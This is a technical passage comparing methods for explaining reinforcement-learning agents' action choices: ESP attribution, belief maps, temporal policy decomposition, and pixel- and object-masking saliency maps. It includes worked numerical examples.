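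Let X_a and X_b be the two prediction vectors. The method moves in a straight line from X_b to X_a and averages the slope of C for each prediction along the way:

Wᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ ( X_b + t (X_a − X_b) ) dt

The slope ∂C/∂xᵢ is how fast the Q-value changes when only prediction i changes. The variable t runs from 0 at action b to 1 at action a.

For example, suppose C multiplies two predictions, x₁ and x₂. The agent predicts (3, 2) for action a and (1, 1) for action b, so the Q-values are 6 and 1, and the preference for a is 5. At point t on the line, the predictions are (1 + 2t, 1 + t). The slope for x₁ is x₂, which rises from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. The slope for x₂ is x₁, which rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2.

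| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a | 3 | 2 | |
| Prediction for b | 1 | 1 | |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | |
| Weight (average slope) | 1.5 | 2 | |
| Share of the preference | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Averaging the slopes along the line gives shares that total exactly 5, because adding up all the small changes between two points gives the whole change. Slopes taken at a single point would give the wrong total. At action a they are 2 and 3, which would give shares of 4 and 3 and a total of 7. At action b they are both 1, and the total would be 3. Lin and colleagues approximate the average with 30 steps, so their shares can be off by a small amount.

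Paths from b to a other than the straight line would divide the 5 differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal shares to two inputs that have equal values and play the same role in the function. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. So soundness by itself guarantees that the shares add up to 5, but doesn't guarantee that 3 and 2 is the only correct division.

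The minimal sufficient explanation also works with shares in place of reward differences. It is more important here because, for an agent with 131 features, the explanation of each comparison would otherwise list 131 reasons.

### Does the agent still play well?

Making an agent base every decision on a handful of named predictions could easily make it worse. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing the ESP agent with two DQNs. One used only the combining network, attached directly to the raw input. The other had exactly the same layers as the ESP agent, including the narrow one where the ESP agent makes its predictions, but learned from the reward alone, so the numbers in that layer had no assigned meaning. They trained every agent 10 times from scratch with different random seeds.

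In Lunar Lander and CartPole, all the agents reached their best scores after about the same amount of experience, and by the end of training there was no statistically detectable difference between them.

Tug of War is a much harder test. Lin and colleagues built it inside StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The map has a top and a bottom lane, and each player has one base in each lane. Before each 30-second wave, a player chooses a lane and spends money on buildings that produce three types of soldier, each of which beats one of the others. A player can have thousands of ways to spend the money. A game lasts at most 40 waves. If it goes the full 40, the player who owns the weakest base loses. The only reward comes at the end of the game. The smaller ESP agent had 17 features: the damage to each of the four bases by each type of soldier (12 features), which base is the weakest at the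 end (four), and whether the game goes the full 40 waves (one). The larger agent had 131 features, which also included income, the number of soldiers that survive in each part of the map, and the damage each type of soldier does to the other types.

The ESP agents did as well as the DQNs or better. With 17 features, the ESP agent consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100 per cent, and it trained more stably than the 131-feature agent or any of the DQNs. The DQN with the same 17-number bottleneck consistently failed to learn, and the DQN with a 131-number bottleneck learned more slowly than the ESP agent.

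Lin and colleagues suspect that a bottleneck of 17 numbers is too narrow for a network that has to learn what to put in it from wins and losses alone. The ESP agent had the same bottleneck, but it also had 17 extra quantities to learn from. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the plain DQNs never received this additional training data. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the ESP design from the effect of the extra data, such as which soldiers damaged which base. It does show that a narrow bottleneck need not hurt performance if someone fills it with well-chosen predictions.

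The result has two other limits. The agents were trained and tested against a single opponent, which had itself been trained by self-play, so a 100 per cent win rate doesn't mean that they had mastered the game. In all three games, the agents received numbers, such as positions and speeds, rather than images, so the experiments don't show that an ESP agent could learn its predictions from an Atari screen.

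### Reading one landing decision

One published explanation concerns a nearly optimal Lunar Lander agent in a dangerous state, with the craft falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent can fire the main, left or right engine or do nothing, and it chooses the main engine. Firing the right engine has almost as high a Q-value, while firing the left engine and doing nothing have much lower ones.

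| Main engine rather than… | Strength of preference | Largest shares | MSX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left engine | Strong | Speed and safe landing | Safe landing alone |
| Doing nothing | Strong | Speed | Speed alone |
| Right engine | Slight | Distance and right leg in the goal | – |

The left engine would speed up the clockwise rotation. Lin and colleagues reason that the agent would then have to correct its course more drastically, which would put the landing at risk, so it makes sense that the landing forecast alone outweighs everything in the left engine's favour. If the agent does nothing, the craft keeps falling too fast, and the speed forecast is the deciding factor. The right engine is a reasonable alternative because it would both slow the fall and straighten the craft. But it would also push the craft further left than the main engine would, making it more likely to miss the goal with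 its right leg. Lin and colleagues call the preference for the main engine over the right one "more arbitrary", though still in line with intuition.

Unlike this account, the explanation itself contains only the predictions, the weights and the shares. It shows that a lower landing forecast counted against the left engine. People who know the game infer that rotation leads to drastic corrections and then to a failed landing, but the GVF network may have arrived at its forecast in some other way. Kearney and colleagues described this limit for predictions made by neural networks.

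Agreement with intuition makes the explanation plausible, but the argument that it is faithful rests on the architecture and would be just as strong if the shares had looked absurd.

In another state, the craft has one leg on the ground and will land safely whatever it does. Here the agent prefers the left engine to doing nothing, but the landing feature has a negative share. Lin and colleagues suggest that the share may be arbitrary, or that it may mean doing nothing would land the craft sooner, which sometimes earns less because the craft can still collect reward by moving toward the centre of the pad. We can't tell from the explanation which reading is right, so the share is hard to interpret even though it is an exact part of the sum.

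A Tug of War example shows why the weights are needed. The opponent's Immortals are attacking the 131-feature agent in the bottom lane. The agent prefers to buy eight buildings that produce Marines, which beat Immortals, rather than five that produce Banelings, which lose to them. It predicts many more Marines after the first choice, so a user who saw only the predictions might conclude that the agent wanted more Marines. But that feature's share is close to zero, meaning it hardly affected the decision. The largest share belongs to the damage that the Immortals are going to do to the agent's base. Lin and colleagues designed ESP to rule out as reasons differences like the number of Marines, which are real but have little effect on the decision.

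### Who supplies the features?

The obvious objection is that people have to provide the features. ESP brings back some of the hand-work that the original DQN had made unnecessary. Someone has to decide what is worth predicting, and then the game has to supply a value for every feature at every training step. (After training this is no longer necessary, because the agent predicts the totals from the state.)

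Lin and colleagues argue that the benefits of the practice outweigh its drawbacks in many applications that need explanations. Meaningful features often exist already, or experts and engineers can produce them with reasonable effort. Without such features, they add, an explanation has to be a picture laid over low-level input, as a saliency map is, and viewers must decide for themselves what concept the marked pixels represent.

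The defence is convincing for the researchers' own experiments, because they designed Tug of War and the simulator supplied the features for Lunar Lander. It is less convincing for a robot with a camera, because the robot's software has no variable for "trolley ahead".

Later work has reduced the number of labels needed to train related agents. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) trained agents that first identify human-named concepts in an image, such as the positions of objects, and then choose an action from those concepts alone. Training such an agent normally requires a concept label for every state, often millions of them. Their method uses labels only for states where several copies of the concept network disagree, and it skips most of the near-identical states that follow one another in play. It needed 500 labels or fewer for three simple tasks, and 5,000 or fewer for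 the Atari games Boxing and Pong, with no loss of performance. These labels came from the games' code and memory, which stood in for a perfect human annotator. When the vision-language model GPT-4o supplied the labels instead, they were good enough in some tasks but not all.

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) also automates the choice of features. One model proposes a list of features from example images. For the Atari game Skiing, the list included the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. Another model writes code to measure the features, and a small, fast network is trained to reproduce the code's output. A decision tree that used these features played nearly as well as an ordinary deep network in three tasks. However, the paper checks the small network against the code's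 output and not the true positions, so this check would not reveal a mistake in the code. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, go further and have a language model write both the agent's input features and its reward function, then revise them based on training results. The method needs access to a simulator's raw state. It also selects features because they help the agent learn, so a person may not understand them.

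None of these projects built an ESP agent. Their features describe the current state, whereas ESP predicts future totals. But ESP-DQN only needs a value for each feature at each step, so a feature detector of this kind could supply its training data. Errors in the detector would then carry over into the predictions, and a GVF labelled "distance to the gate" would forecast the detector's output rather than the actual distance. Agents that depend on predefined concepts also face a problem raised in *CDE* (2025), because the concepts may vary from one environment to the next. For example, a list made for Skiing is of little use in Pong.

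Even if features took no effort to design, omissions would still be a problem, because an ESP agent's explanations can only use the features someone has chosen. Suppose the delivery robot's features include the time it spends in the left corridor but not collisions. If most collisions happen in that corridor, the combining function can learn to lower the Q-value of any action that leads there. The robot would act safely, and the shares would add up exactly. But an engineer reading the explanation would learn only that the robot avoids the corridor because it expects to spend time there, and nothing about the trolleys.

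## The case for recording what the agent expects beside its Q-values

An explanation built on chosen features can only cover what a designer included. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield avoid choosing features by forecasting visits to the task's own states and actions. Beside its Q-values, their agent learns a belief map for each action in each state. The map gives the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit each state-action pair in the game from then on. For a taxi on a grid, it can be drawn as a street plan with the taxi's expected positions shaded. The agent still learns its Q-values as usual, so adding the map can't make it play worse.

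Yau and colleagues start from how people explain one another's actions. When we say that someone took an umbrella to stay dry, we name an outcome they wanted. They want to explain an agent's actions in the same way, by its intended outcome. Saliency maps and other methods borrowed from image classifiers show what in the present situation drives an action, but not what the action is meant to achieve. For a DQN, "intended" can only mean "expected if it keeps taking greedy actions", which includes side effects, such as the many squares a taxi passes through only to get somewhere else.

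### Two futures behind the same values

Yau and colleagues also argue that the intended outcome must be recorded during training, because no general method can recover it from the Q-values afterwards. Their proof is a counterexample, a small chain of states in which two different futures have the same value.

Two agents can have identical Q-values but expect to visit different states. In a five-state example, an agent can only move from A to B. From B it can go up to C or down to D, and both lead to E, where it collects a reward of 10 and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the Q-value is 10 at E, 9 at C and D, 8.1 for either move from B, and 7.29 at A. These values are the same for an agent that always goes up at B and one that always goes down, but their belief maps at A differ. The first agent expects 0.81 discounted visits to C and none to D, and the second expects the reverse. A method that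 uses only the Q-values gets the same input for both agents, so it must give the same answer about which states they expect to visit, and that answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

Towers and colleagues make a similar point about time, that a list of future rewards can't be recovered from the Q-value it adds up to. The chain supports a stronger claim, because even the complete table of Q-values doesn't determine the route.

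A NeurIPS reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* pointed out that one counterexample shows only that recovery is sometimes impossible. The example also depends on a tie between optimal policies. If the lower path were one step longer, the Q-values at B would show that a greedy agent goes up, and anyone who knew where each action leads could trace the rest of the route.

Even when moves tie in Q-value, the agent's program has to pick one. If it always takes the first action on its list, it will go up every time, and an observer can find this out by placing the agent at A and watching. The policy and the environment together therefore provide the information missing from the Q-values. A belief map is what reinforcement learning already called the successor representation, but for state-action pairs instead of states. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*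 (2026) defines the successor representation as the expected discounted number of visits to each state after a given action. *Successor Feature Landmarks for Long-Horizon Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it depends only on the policy and on how the environment responds to actions. Anyone who has both can therefore estimate it after training.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, had already taken this route. They run the trained policy forward in a model of the environment, which can be given or learned separately, and translate the states it passes through into concepts such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap". A user can also propose a different course, such as going right until the wall and then up. The method raises the values of the proposed actions, derives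 a second policy from the changed values, simulates that one too, and reports the consequences that differ.

The same reviewer asked what belief maps add to such a simulation. Yau and colleagues reply that a simulation shows what the agent does in the test environment, while a belief map shows what it learned to expect in training. They illustrate the difference with a poorly trained blackjack agent. In the delivery robot's case, a belief map recorded before the trolley appeared would help explain why the robot turned left, because it would show the robot passing freely along the left corridor. A simulation of the corridor as it is now would show a crash, which would not help explain the turn.

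The reviewer accepted the reply in principle but was not convinced that the problem is common. The reviewer wrote that cases in which the two differ can be engineered, but that showing realistic ones would need more experiments. The conference's summary of the reviews for *What Did You Think Would Happen?* also calls the mismatch between the agent's model and the true environment a major assumption that the paper should have stated at the start.

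The reply also covers somewhat less than it seems to. An engineer who has kept a copy of the training environment can run the policy there, which removes the difference between training and testing. A belief map can still reveal errors in what the agent has learned, such as the wrong value for a route it has rarely tried, but whether it does depends on how the agent learns the map.

### Updating the map with the Q-values

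Write H(s,a) for the belief map of action a in state s. After every step, Yau and colleagues update it in the same way as the Q-value:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a⁺) − H(s,a) ]

Here 1(s,a) is a list with a 1 for the pair the agent has just visited and a 0 for every other pair, and a⁺ is the greedy action in the new state. Each entry of the map is a GVF whose feature is a visit to one pair. The map uses the same experience as the Q-value, in the same order, with the same learning rate, discount factor and greedy action.

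Suppose the delivery robot turns left at a junction, which earns nothing, and then drives forward to the lift, which earns 10 and ends the episode. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Every value starts at zero. The table shows how the Q-value and belief map for turning left change.

| After the left turn on | Visits to "turn left" | Visits to "drive forward" | Visits × reward | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
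| Trip 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trip 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Trip 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Many trips | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |

On the first trip the robot has not yet learned that driving forward leads to reward, so neither the Q-value nor the belief map includes anything beyond the junction. Both then grow at the same rate. On trip 3 the map is wrong about the future, because the robot will certainly drive forward, but the Q-value is wrong to exactly the same extent. This is the best argument for treating a belief map as a record of what the agent has learned.

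The agreement between the last two columns is what Yau and colleagues call consistency. If R is the reward map, which gives the reward for each pair, then multiplying the two maps entry by entry and adding up the products gives the Q-value:

H(s,a) · R = Q(s,a)

The products also split the Q-value by place, as reward decomposition splits it by type and TRD by time. This helps with the problem of side effects. For example, the robot expects to visit both the junction and the corridor, but the corridor accounts for all 9 points.

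The proof that consistency holds throughout training is by induction, with one step for the start of training and one for each update. Suppose consistency holds for every pair before an update. Multiplying both sides of the update by R turns H(s,a) into Q(s,a), 1(s,a) into the reward r for the pair just visited, and H(s′,a⁺) into Q(s′,a⁺), the highest Q-value in the new state. The result is the ordinary Q-learning update, so the new map multiplied by R is the new Q-value. The proof requires that a pair always brings the same reward, because otherwise R has no single entry for it. In blackjack the same decision can win or lose, so Yau and colleagues added separate end states for winning, losing, drawing and going bust.

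The induction also needs a starting point. Setting every Q-value and map to zero provides one, since an empty map multiplied by R gives 0. Designers sometimes start Q-values high instead, to encourage exploration. If every Q-value started at 5 and every map at zero, each Q-value would be 5 higher than its map multiplied by R. With the robot's settings, the first update of a pair that leads to another would reduce that gap only to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.75. In a table, the gap fades as the agent keeps visiting every pair, so the map eventually becomes consistent with the Q-values. Until then, part of the agent's preference may come from the starting values rather than from the visits it expects.

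A map can be consistent with the Q-values and still be wrong. In the five-state chain, the map through C and the map through D both multiply to 7.29 at A, so either map would fit either agent's Q-values. Because of this ambiguity, nobody can infer the future an agent expects from its Q-values or use them to confirm that a map of that future is right. The shared updates tie a map to one agent rather than the other. One of the conference reviewers suggested testing the maps directly by building an agent whose plan is known in advance and comparing its belief map with that plan.

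### From a table to a network

For a DQN, a second network outputs the belief map. It learns by reducing the squared difference between H(s,a) and the target 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a⁺), where a⁺ is still the DQN's greedy action. The proof no longer applies, for two reasons. Both networks start from random weights, so the Q-values and the belief map disagree before training begins. Updates also no longer change one entry at a time, because adjusting the weights for one screen changes the outputs for others, and these changes differ between the two networks. The belief network therefore need not make the same errors as the DQN, and those shared errors were the main reason to trust the map as a record.

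An engineer who knows the rewards can still measure the gap between H(s,a) · R and Q(s,a). A large gap shows that something is wrong, but a small one can be weak evidence that the map is right. In CartPole, the pole-balancing game, the agent normally earns 1 point for every step it survives. R is then 1 everywhere, so any map whose entries sum to about Q(s,a) gives a small gap, wherever it places the cart.

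CartPole also shows how much the two networks can differ. The DQN received four continuous values for the cart and the pole, while the belief network received one of 162 coarse states, each covering a range of those values. Within one such range, the DQN might push left for some angles and right for others, but the belief network gets the same input for all of them and can only learn an average of what follows. A reviewer asked what to conclude from the DQN's fuzzier maps in this game. The blur could equally come from uncertainty about the future or from the coarse input, and the maps alone don't show which.

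The coarse states were meant to keep the map small, since it needs an entry for every state-action pair. The standard Taxi game has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 pairs. Storing a belief map for each pair takes 9 million entries, compared with 3,000 Q-values. Towers and colleagues write that nobody has shown that this kind of explanation scales to complex environments.

Successor features are the usual remedy for the size problem. A network learns to describe each state by a fixed number of features, and the agent forecasts the discounted totals of those features rather than visits to single states. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* describes a version that learns features it can use to predict the reward and reconstruct the state. The forecasts then fit in a short list, but the learned features have no names, so the list means little to a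 person. Someone would have to choose the features to make the list readable, and belief maps were meant to avoid that work.

### Two routes for a taxi

Belief maps are easiest to read in Taxi, the grid game in which Yau and colleagues found value ambiguity. Saulières reproduces a whole episode as a row of pictures, each showing the grid at one moment. The more firmly the agent expects to visit a square, the more strongly that square is coloured, so a viewer can see the planned route to the passenger before the taxi has driven it.

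To explain a preference, Yau and colleagues subtract the map of one action from the map of the other. Squares that the taxi would reach at the same time either way cancel out, leaving only the places where the plans differ. In their example of value ambiguity, two routes were equally good, and the subtraction showed one as positive entries and the other as negative ones. Choosing one over the other made no difference, but the maps showed which routes the agent was choosing between. Two almost equal Q-values would also have shown that the choice hardly mattered, but they could also have come from a single route with a short delay at the start.

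The subtraction is harder to read when the routes have different lengths. A square that both routes cross then stays visible, because the taxi reaches it later on one of them and that visit is discounted more. A coloured square in a contrast can therefore mean that only one route crosses it or that one route reaches it sooner.

A belief map has the same difficulty within a single route, since it adds up all discounted future visits. With γ = 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean a visit that is certain to happen in two steps or an 81 per cent chance of being there now. In a task with uncertain events, a viewer will often want to know which of these it means.

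### Forecasting each step for a finished policy

Ruggeri and colleagues keep the time steps apart. Their method, temporal policy decomposition or TPD, takes a policy that has finished training and learns its expected future outcomes, or EFOs. An EFO is the average value of some outcome o exactly h steps after an action:

O_h(s,a) = E[ o_h ], after taking a in s and then following the policy

The outcome can be a reward or an event that counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. For an event, the EFO is the probability that it happens at that step. If the events cover every possibility without overlapping, and each always brings the same reward, then the expected reward at each step is the sum of each event's probability times its reward. Discounting one event's probabilities and adding them over time gives the expected discounted number of times it happens, which is what a belief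 map would record.

To learn EFOs, Ruggeri and colleagues use fixed-horizon values, which count only the next h steps:

G_h(s,a) = E[ o₀ + γo₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹oₕ₋₁ ]

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed ways of learning such values for a different purpose. An ordinary value estimate updates toward itself, and with neural networks this can make learning unstable. A fixed-horizon value updates only toward the value for a shorter horizon:

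G_h(s,a) ← G_h(s,a) + α [ o + γ G_{h−1}(s′,a′) − G_h(s,a) ]

The action a′ is the one the policy takes in the new state, and G₀ is always 0. The one-step value therefore has a fixed target and settles first. The two-step value can settle next, and so on. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that when the values are stored in a table, the values for every horizon converge to the correct ones, as long as the data keep covering every action in every state and the learning rates shrink suitably.

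De Asis and colleagues had pointed out that subtracting the values for neighbouring horizons gives the expected reward at a single step. TPD recovers the EFOs in this way:

O_h(s,a) = [ G_{h+1}(s,a) − G_h(s,a) ] / γʰ

For example, suppose a taxi is four moves from its passenger and has a 1 in 10 chance of being held up by traffic on each move. With γ = 1, the correct total for the event "pickup" is 0 over the next four steps, 0.66 over five and 0.92 over six. Subtracting each total from the next gives a 66 per cent chance of a pickup on the fifth step and a 26 per cent chance on the sixth.

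Ruggeri and colleagues use this indirect method because a contrastive explanation also needs forecasts for actions that the policy rejects, and those actions would rarely appear in data recorded while the policy ran. Their conclusion that EFOs can't be learned directly from data collected by another policy is too strong. TRD does something very similar when it shifts the next state's list by one place. Subtracting the updates for two neighbouring horizons also gives a direct update of O_h toward O_{h−1} in the next state. In a table with the same starting values and learning rates, the direct and indirect updates give identical forecasts. Unlike TRD, TPD can forecast any outcome and leaves the policy unchanged.

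### Ten units of fuel or nine

To test TPD, Ruggeri and colleagues made Taxi less predictable. Every move uses a unit of fuel, even the one in ten where traffic keeps the taxi in place. The agent gets a reward of 10 for a pickup and 20 for a drop-off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. They trained a near-optimal policy with tabular Q-learning rather than a DQN, then trained a separate explainer for each of six events, with a horizon of 30 steps.

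One comparison concerns two states that differ only in whether the taxi has 10 units of fuel or 9.

| Starting fuel | Refuelling | Pickup | Drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Possible, mainly after early traffic | Steps 4–5 | Steps 9–10 |
| 9 | Likely during steps 4–12 | From step 18 | From about step 23 |

With 10 units the policy tries to finish the trip directly, and with 9 it goes to the petrol station first. A viewer who saw only the first move could not tell that there was a threshold, or that the plan with 10 units can still change if traffic comes early.

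The EFOs show that the policy switches between 9 and 10 units of fuel, but explaining why takes some arithmetic. With 10 units, Ruggeri and colleagues attribute the possible failure at step 10 to three traffic delays. If the taxi never turned back to refuel, three or more delays in ten moves would happen about 7 per cent of the time. With 9 units, two delays would be enough, and two or more in nine moves happen about 23 per cent of the time. At a penalty of 100, going from 10 units to 9 therefore raises the expected loss from about 7 points to about 23, which makes a long detour worthwhile. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer who wanted the taxi to refuel even with 10 units could use the forecasts to adjust the penalty.

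In the second example, the best action is to drive south and the alternative is to drive east. If the taxi goes south, it will most likely pick up its passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7, but it has about a one-half chance of running out of fuel at step 6. If it goes east, it will refuel first. The difference in expected rewards shows that the eastern route carries a comparable risk of running out, one step sooner. A viewer who saw only the event forecasts might miss this and conclude that the policy is reckless. South is better because it brings the rewards sooner and avoids the penalty for a longer trip.

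This example also shows a danger of simulating only the most likely future, a criticism Ruggeri and colleagues make of van der Waa's method. Each move is far more likely to succeed than to fail, so the most likely trip south has no traffic and ends with a satisfied passenger. The simulation would not show the chance of running out, which is nearly as great. The criticism applies to the simplest version of the method, since van der Waa and colleagues also allow for a chain of possible states with their probabilities. Repeated simulations would also reveal the risk.

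*TalkToAgent* chooses simulation because this method works on an existing agent, and it counts TPD among the methods that require retraining the agent. But TPD trains only the explainers, and needs new experience to do so. Simulation instead needs a simulator, which *TalkToAgent* acknowledges may not be available in real applications.

### The agent's expectation or the policy's future

A belief map in a table and a set of EFOs can look very similar when drawn on the same grid, but they represent different things. Ruggeri and colleagues trained their policy for 500,000 steps and the explainers for 5 million, so the explainers had ten times as much experience as the agent. The extra training makes sense if the aim is to forecast what the policy will do, and on average the forecasts came close to exact calculations. But an EFO may then contain knowledge that played no part in the agent's learning.

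Ruggeri and colleagues found that most errors in their event forecasts were underestimates, which they attributed to starting every value at zero. Underestimating is a defect in a forecast of the future, but a belief map should record the same underestimate, because the agent's Q-value is too low for the same reason. After the delivery robot's first three trips, its map gave 0.45 visits to the corridor rather than 0.9, and its Q-value for turning left was 4.5 rather than 9. An explainer trained on thousands of further trips would give the true figure of 0.9, which would not explain why the robot still valued the turn so little.

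The distinction is less sharp with a deep belief network, because the network makes errors of its own. Its map is an estimate learned separately from the same experience. It is closer to the agent's expectation than a simulation of today's corridor would be, but it is no longer guaranteed to match that expectation. The agent doesn't use the forecast to choose an action in either method.

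## The case for saliency maps on the trained network

Most saliency methods need no extra training, unlike TRD, ESP, belief maps and EFOs. They work on a DQN already in use and probe the same weights that choose its actions, so there is no second network to introduce errors.

Saliency methods also work when the only reward is a change in the score, and nobody has to list features in advance, so they can reveal that a network depends on something no designer would have listed. Zahavy and colleagues found that the value estimates of their DQNs depended on the pixels that display the score. In Breakout, a player who clears the wall of bricks gets a second wall, and only the score distinguishes the two screens. Each wall is worth 448 points, and the best agents of the time stopped at around 450. Zahavy and colleagues suspect that the networks had overfitted to the score display and so treated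 a familiar screen as a new one. They suggested testing this by training an agent without those pixels. An ESP agent with features for the ball, the paddle and the bricks could not have revealed the dependence on the score display.

### The slope at each pixel

The simplest saliency map shows how fast the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. For the Q-value of action a, the saliency of pixel p is the size of the slope:

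G_p = | ∂Q(s,a) / ∂s_p |

Here s_p is the brightness of the pixel. If raising it by 0.01 moves the Q-value from 5.20 to 5.23, the slope is 3. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for all the pixels, so this method takes very little computation.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew such maps for a variant of the DQN that computes each Q-value from two streams:

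Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (average of A(s,b) over all actions b)

V(s) is the value of the state, and A(s,a) is the advantage of one action over the others. Only the advantages affect the choice, because V(s) is the same for every action. Wang and colleagues mapped the slopes of V and of the highest advantage separately. In the racing game Enduro, the value depended on the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage depended on very little when the road was empty, but when a car was directly in front and steering mattered, it depended on that car.

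A saliency map of a Q-value mixes a pixel's effect on the state's value with its effect on the choice between actions, and the first can easily dominate. Wang and colleagues report that in Seaquest the Q-values of a trained network's best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. A pixel can therefore have a large effect on the Q-value and none on the choice. One remedy is to take the slope of the preference Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), which cancels anything that affects both Q-values equally.

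### Blurring a patch of the screen

Slopes describe tiny changes to single pixels, and these often correspond to nothing that could happen in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found the resulting maps hard to read and proposed blurring a small patch instead. If I is the current frame and B is a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

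I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it, so only the patch becomes blurred. The saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared changes in the network's action scores z:

S = ½ ‖ z(I) − z(I′) ‖²

For a DQN, the Q-values would replace z. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the blurring at every fifth pixel in both directions on an 80 by 80 frame, which takes 256 blurred copies. They preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds new edges and a new colour, whereas blurring the ball in Pong, for example, only makes its position less certain.

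Their agents used A3C, an algorithm whose network outputs action scores and a separate estimate of the state's value, so their results are not direct evidence about DQNs. But the results do show how a map can help find a fault. Some of their Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and the maps suggested that these agents were following the corridors they had cleared of dots and ignoring the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

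### A cue planted by the experimenters

Nobody knew beforehand what the Ms. Pac-Man agents depended on, so that example cannot show that the map was right. Greydanus and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the answer. They added a few pixels to the top of each frame in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. For one group, these pixels encoded the most likely action of a strong expert agent. For a control group, the pixels were random. Both groups learned to imitate the expert, so the first group could succeed by reading the added pixels, but the control group had to use the game itself.

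After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the hint-reading agents from the controls by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, centring on the hint pixels for the hint-reading agents and on the game for the controls.

The control group makes this good evidence. Both groups saw similar pixels in the same place, so a method that only marked bright spots or sharp edges would have marked them for both. However, the cue was easy to find because it was compact, never moved, and contained the whole answer, whereas an ordinary agent has to combine information about several moving objects. Even with this easy cue, the hint-reading agents' maps also marked the ball in some frames.

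### Masking an object

A person who looks at a blurred-patch map still has to work out which object each bright region belongs to. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, instead remove whole objects from the screen. Their program finds each object by sliding a small template picture across the frame, paints over the object in the background colour, and runs the network again. The saliency of the object is

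w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a)

where s_o is the screen without the object. A positive w means that the object raises the predicted reward, as food might, and a negative w means that it lowers it, as a ghost might. The blurring method loses this distinction because it squares the changes.

Masking works on an existing DQN without changing it, but someone must first specify which objects to look for. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the object templates by hand for each game, and an object without a template gets no score.

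The formula also has the problem that Wang's two streams exposed. As an example with invented Q-values, suppose Pac-Man can go left, right or up at a junction, and the network prefers right.

| Object masked | Left | Right | Up | w for going right | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 5 | – | Right |
| Spare-life icon | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| Cherry on the right | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Left |
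| Ghost on the left | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | Left |

The icon and the cherry both get a saliency of 3, but only the cherry affects the choice. Masking the icon lowers every Q-value by 3, so right still beats left by 2. The ghost gets a saliency of 0 because it doesn't affect the value of going right, although without it Pac-Man would go left. A map of w would therefore mark the irrelevant icon and leave out the ghost. Measuring changes in the preference for right over left corrects both mistakes, because masking either the cherry or the ghost changes it from 2 to −1, while masking the icon doesn't change it.

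### Keeping only the effects on the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to remove effects that all the actions share. It turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when an object disappears:

P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

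Δp = P(s,a) − P(s_o,a)

Adding the same number to every Q-value leaves the shares as they were, so a change common to all actions gives Δp = 0. A further term lowers the score of objects that mainly rearrange the other actions. Leaving out the chosen action, SARFA computes the shares of the rest with and without the object, and measures how far they differ by a quantity D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is 0 when they are identical. The final score S is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, which is low whenever either of them is low:

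K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

At the junction, going right has a share of 0.84. Masking the icon leaves the share at 0.84, masking the cherry lowers it to 0.21, and masking the ghost lowers it to 0.27. The SARFA scores are 0 for the icon, 0.77 for the cherry and 0.67 for the ghost. Masking the ghost also changes how left compares with up, which lowers K from 1 to 0.81 and slightly reduces the ghost's score.

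It is debatable whether this should lower the ghost's saliency. Puri and colleagues illustrate the rule with a chess position in which removing a black pawn would make a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the move played. They call the pawn irrelevant. It doesn't help explain why the chosen move is good, but it does help explain why the bishop didn't make the other move. SARFA therefore doesn't quite give a contrastive explanation.

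The scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. Suppose the Q-values of two actions differ by 0.04, like the average gap in Seaquest, and removing an object exactly reverses that gap. Removing the object changes the agent's choice, yet its SARFA score is only about 0.04. If every Q-value were 100 times larger, the agent would make the same choices but the score would be 0.98.

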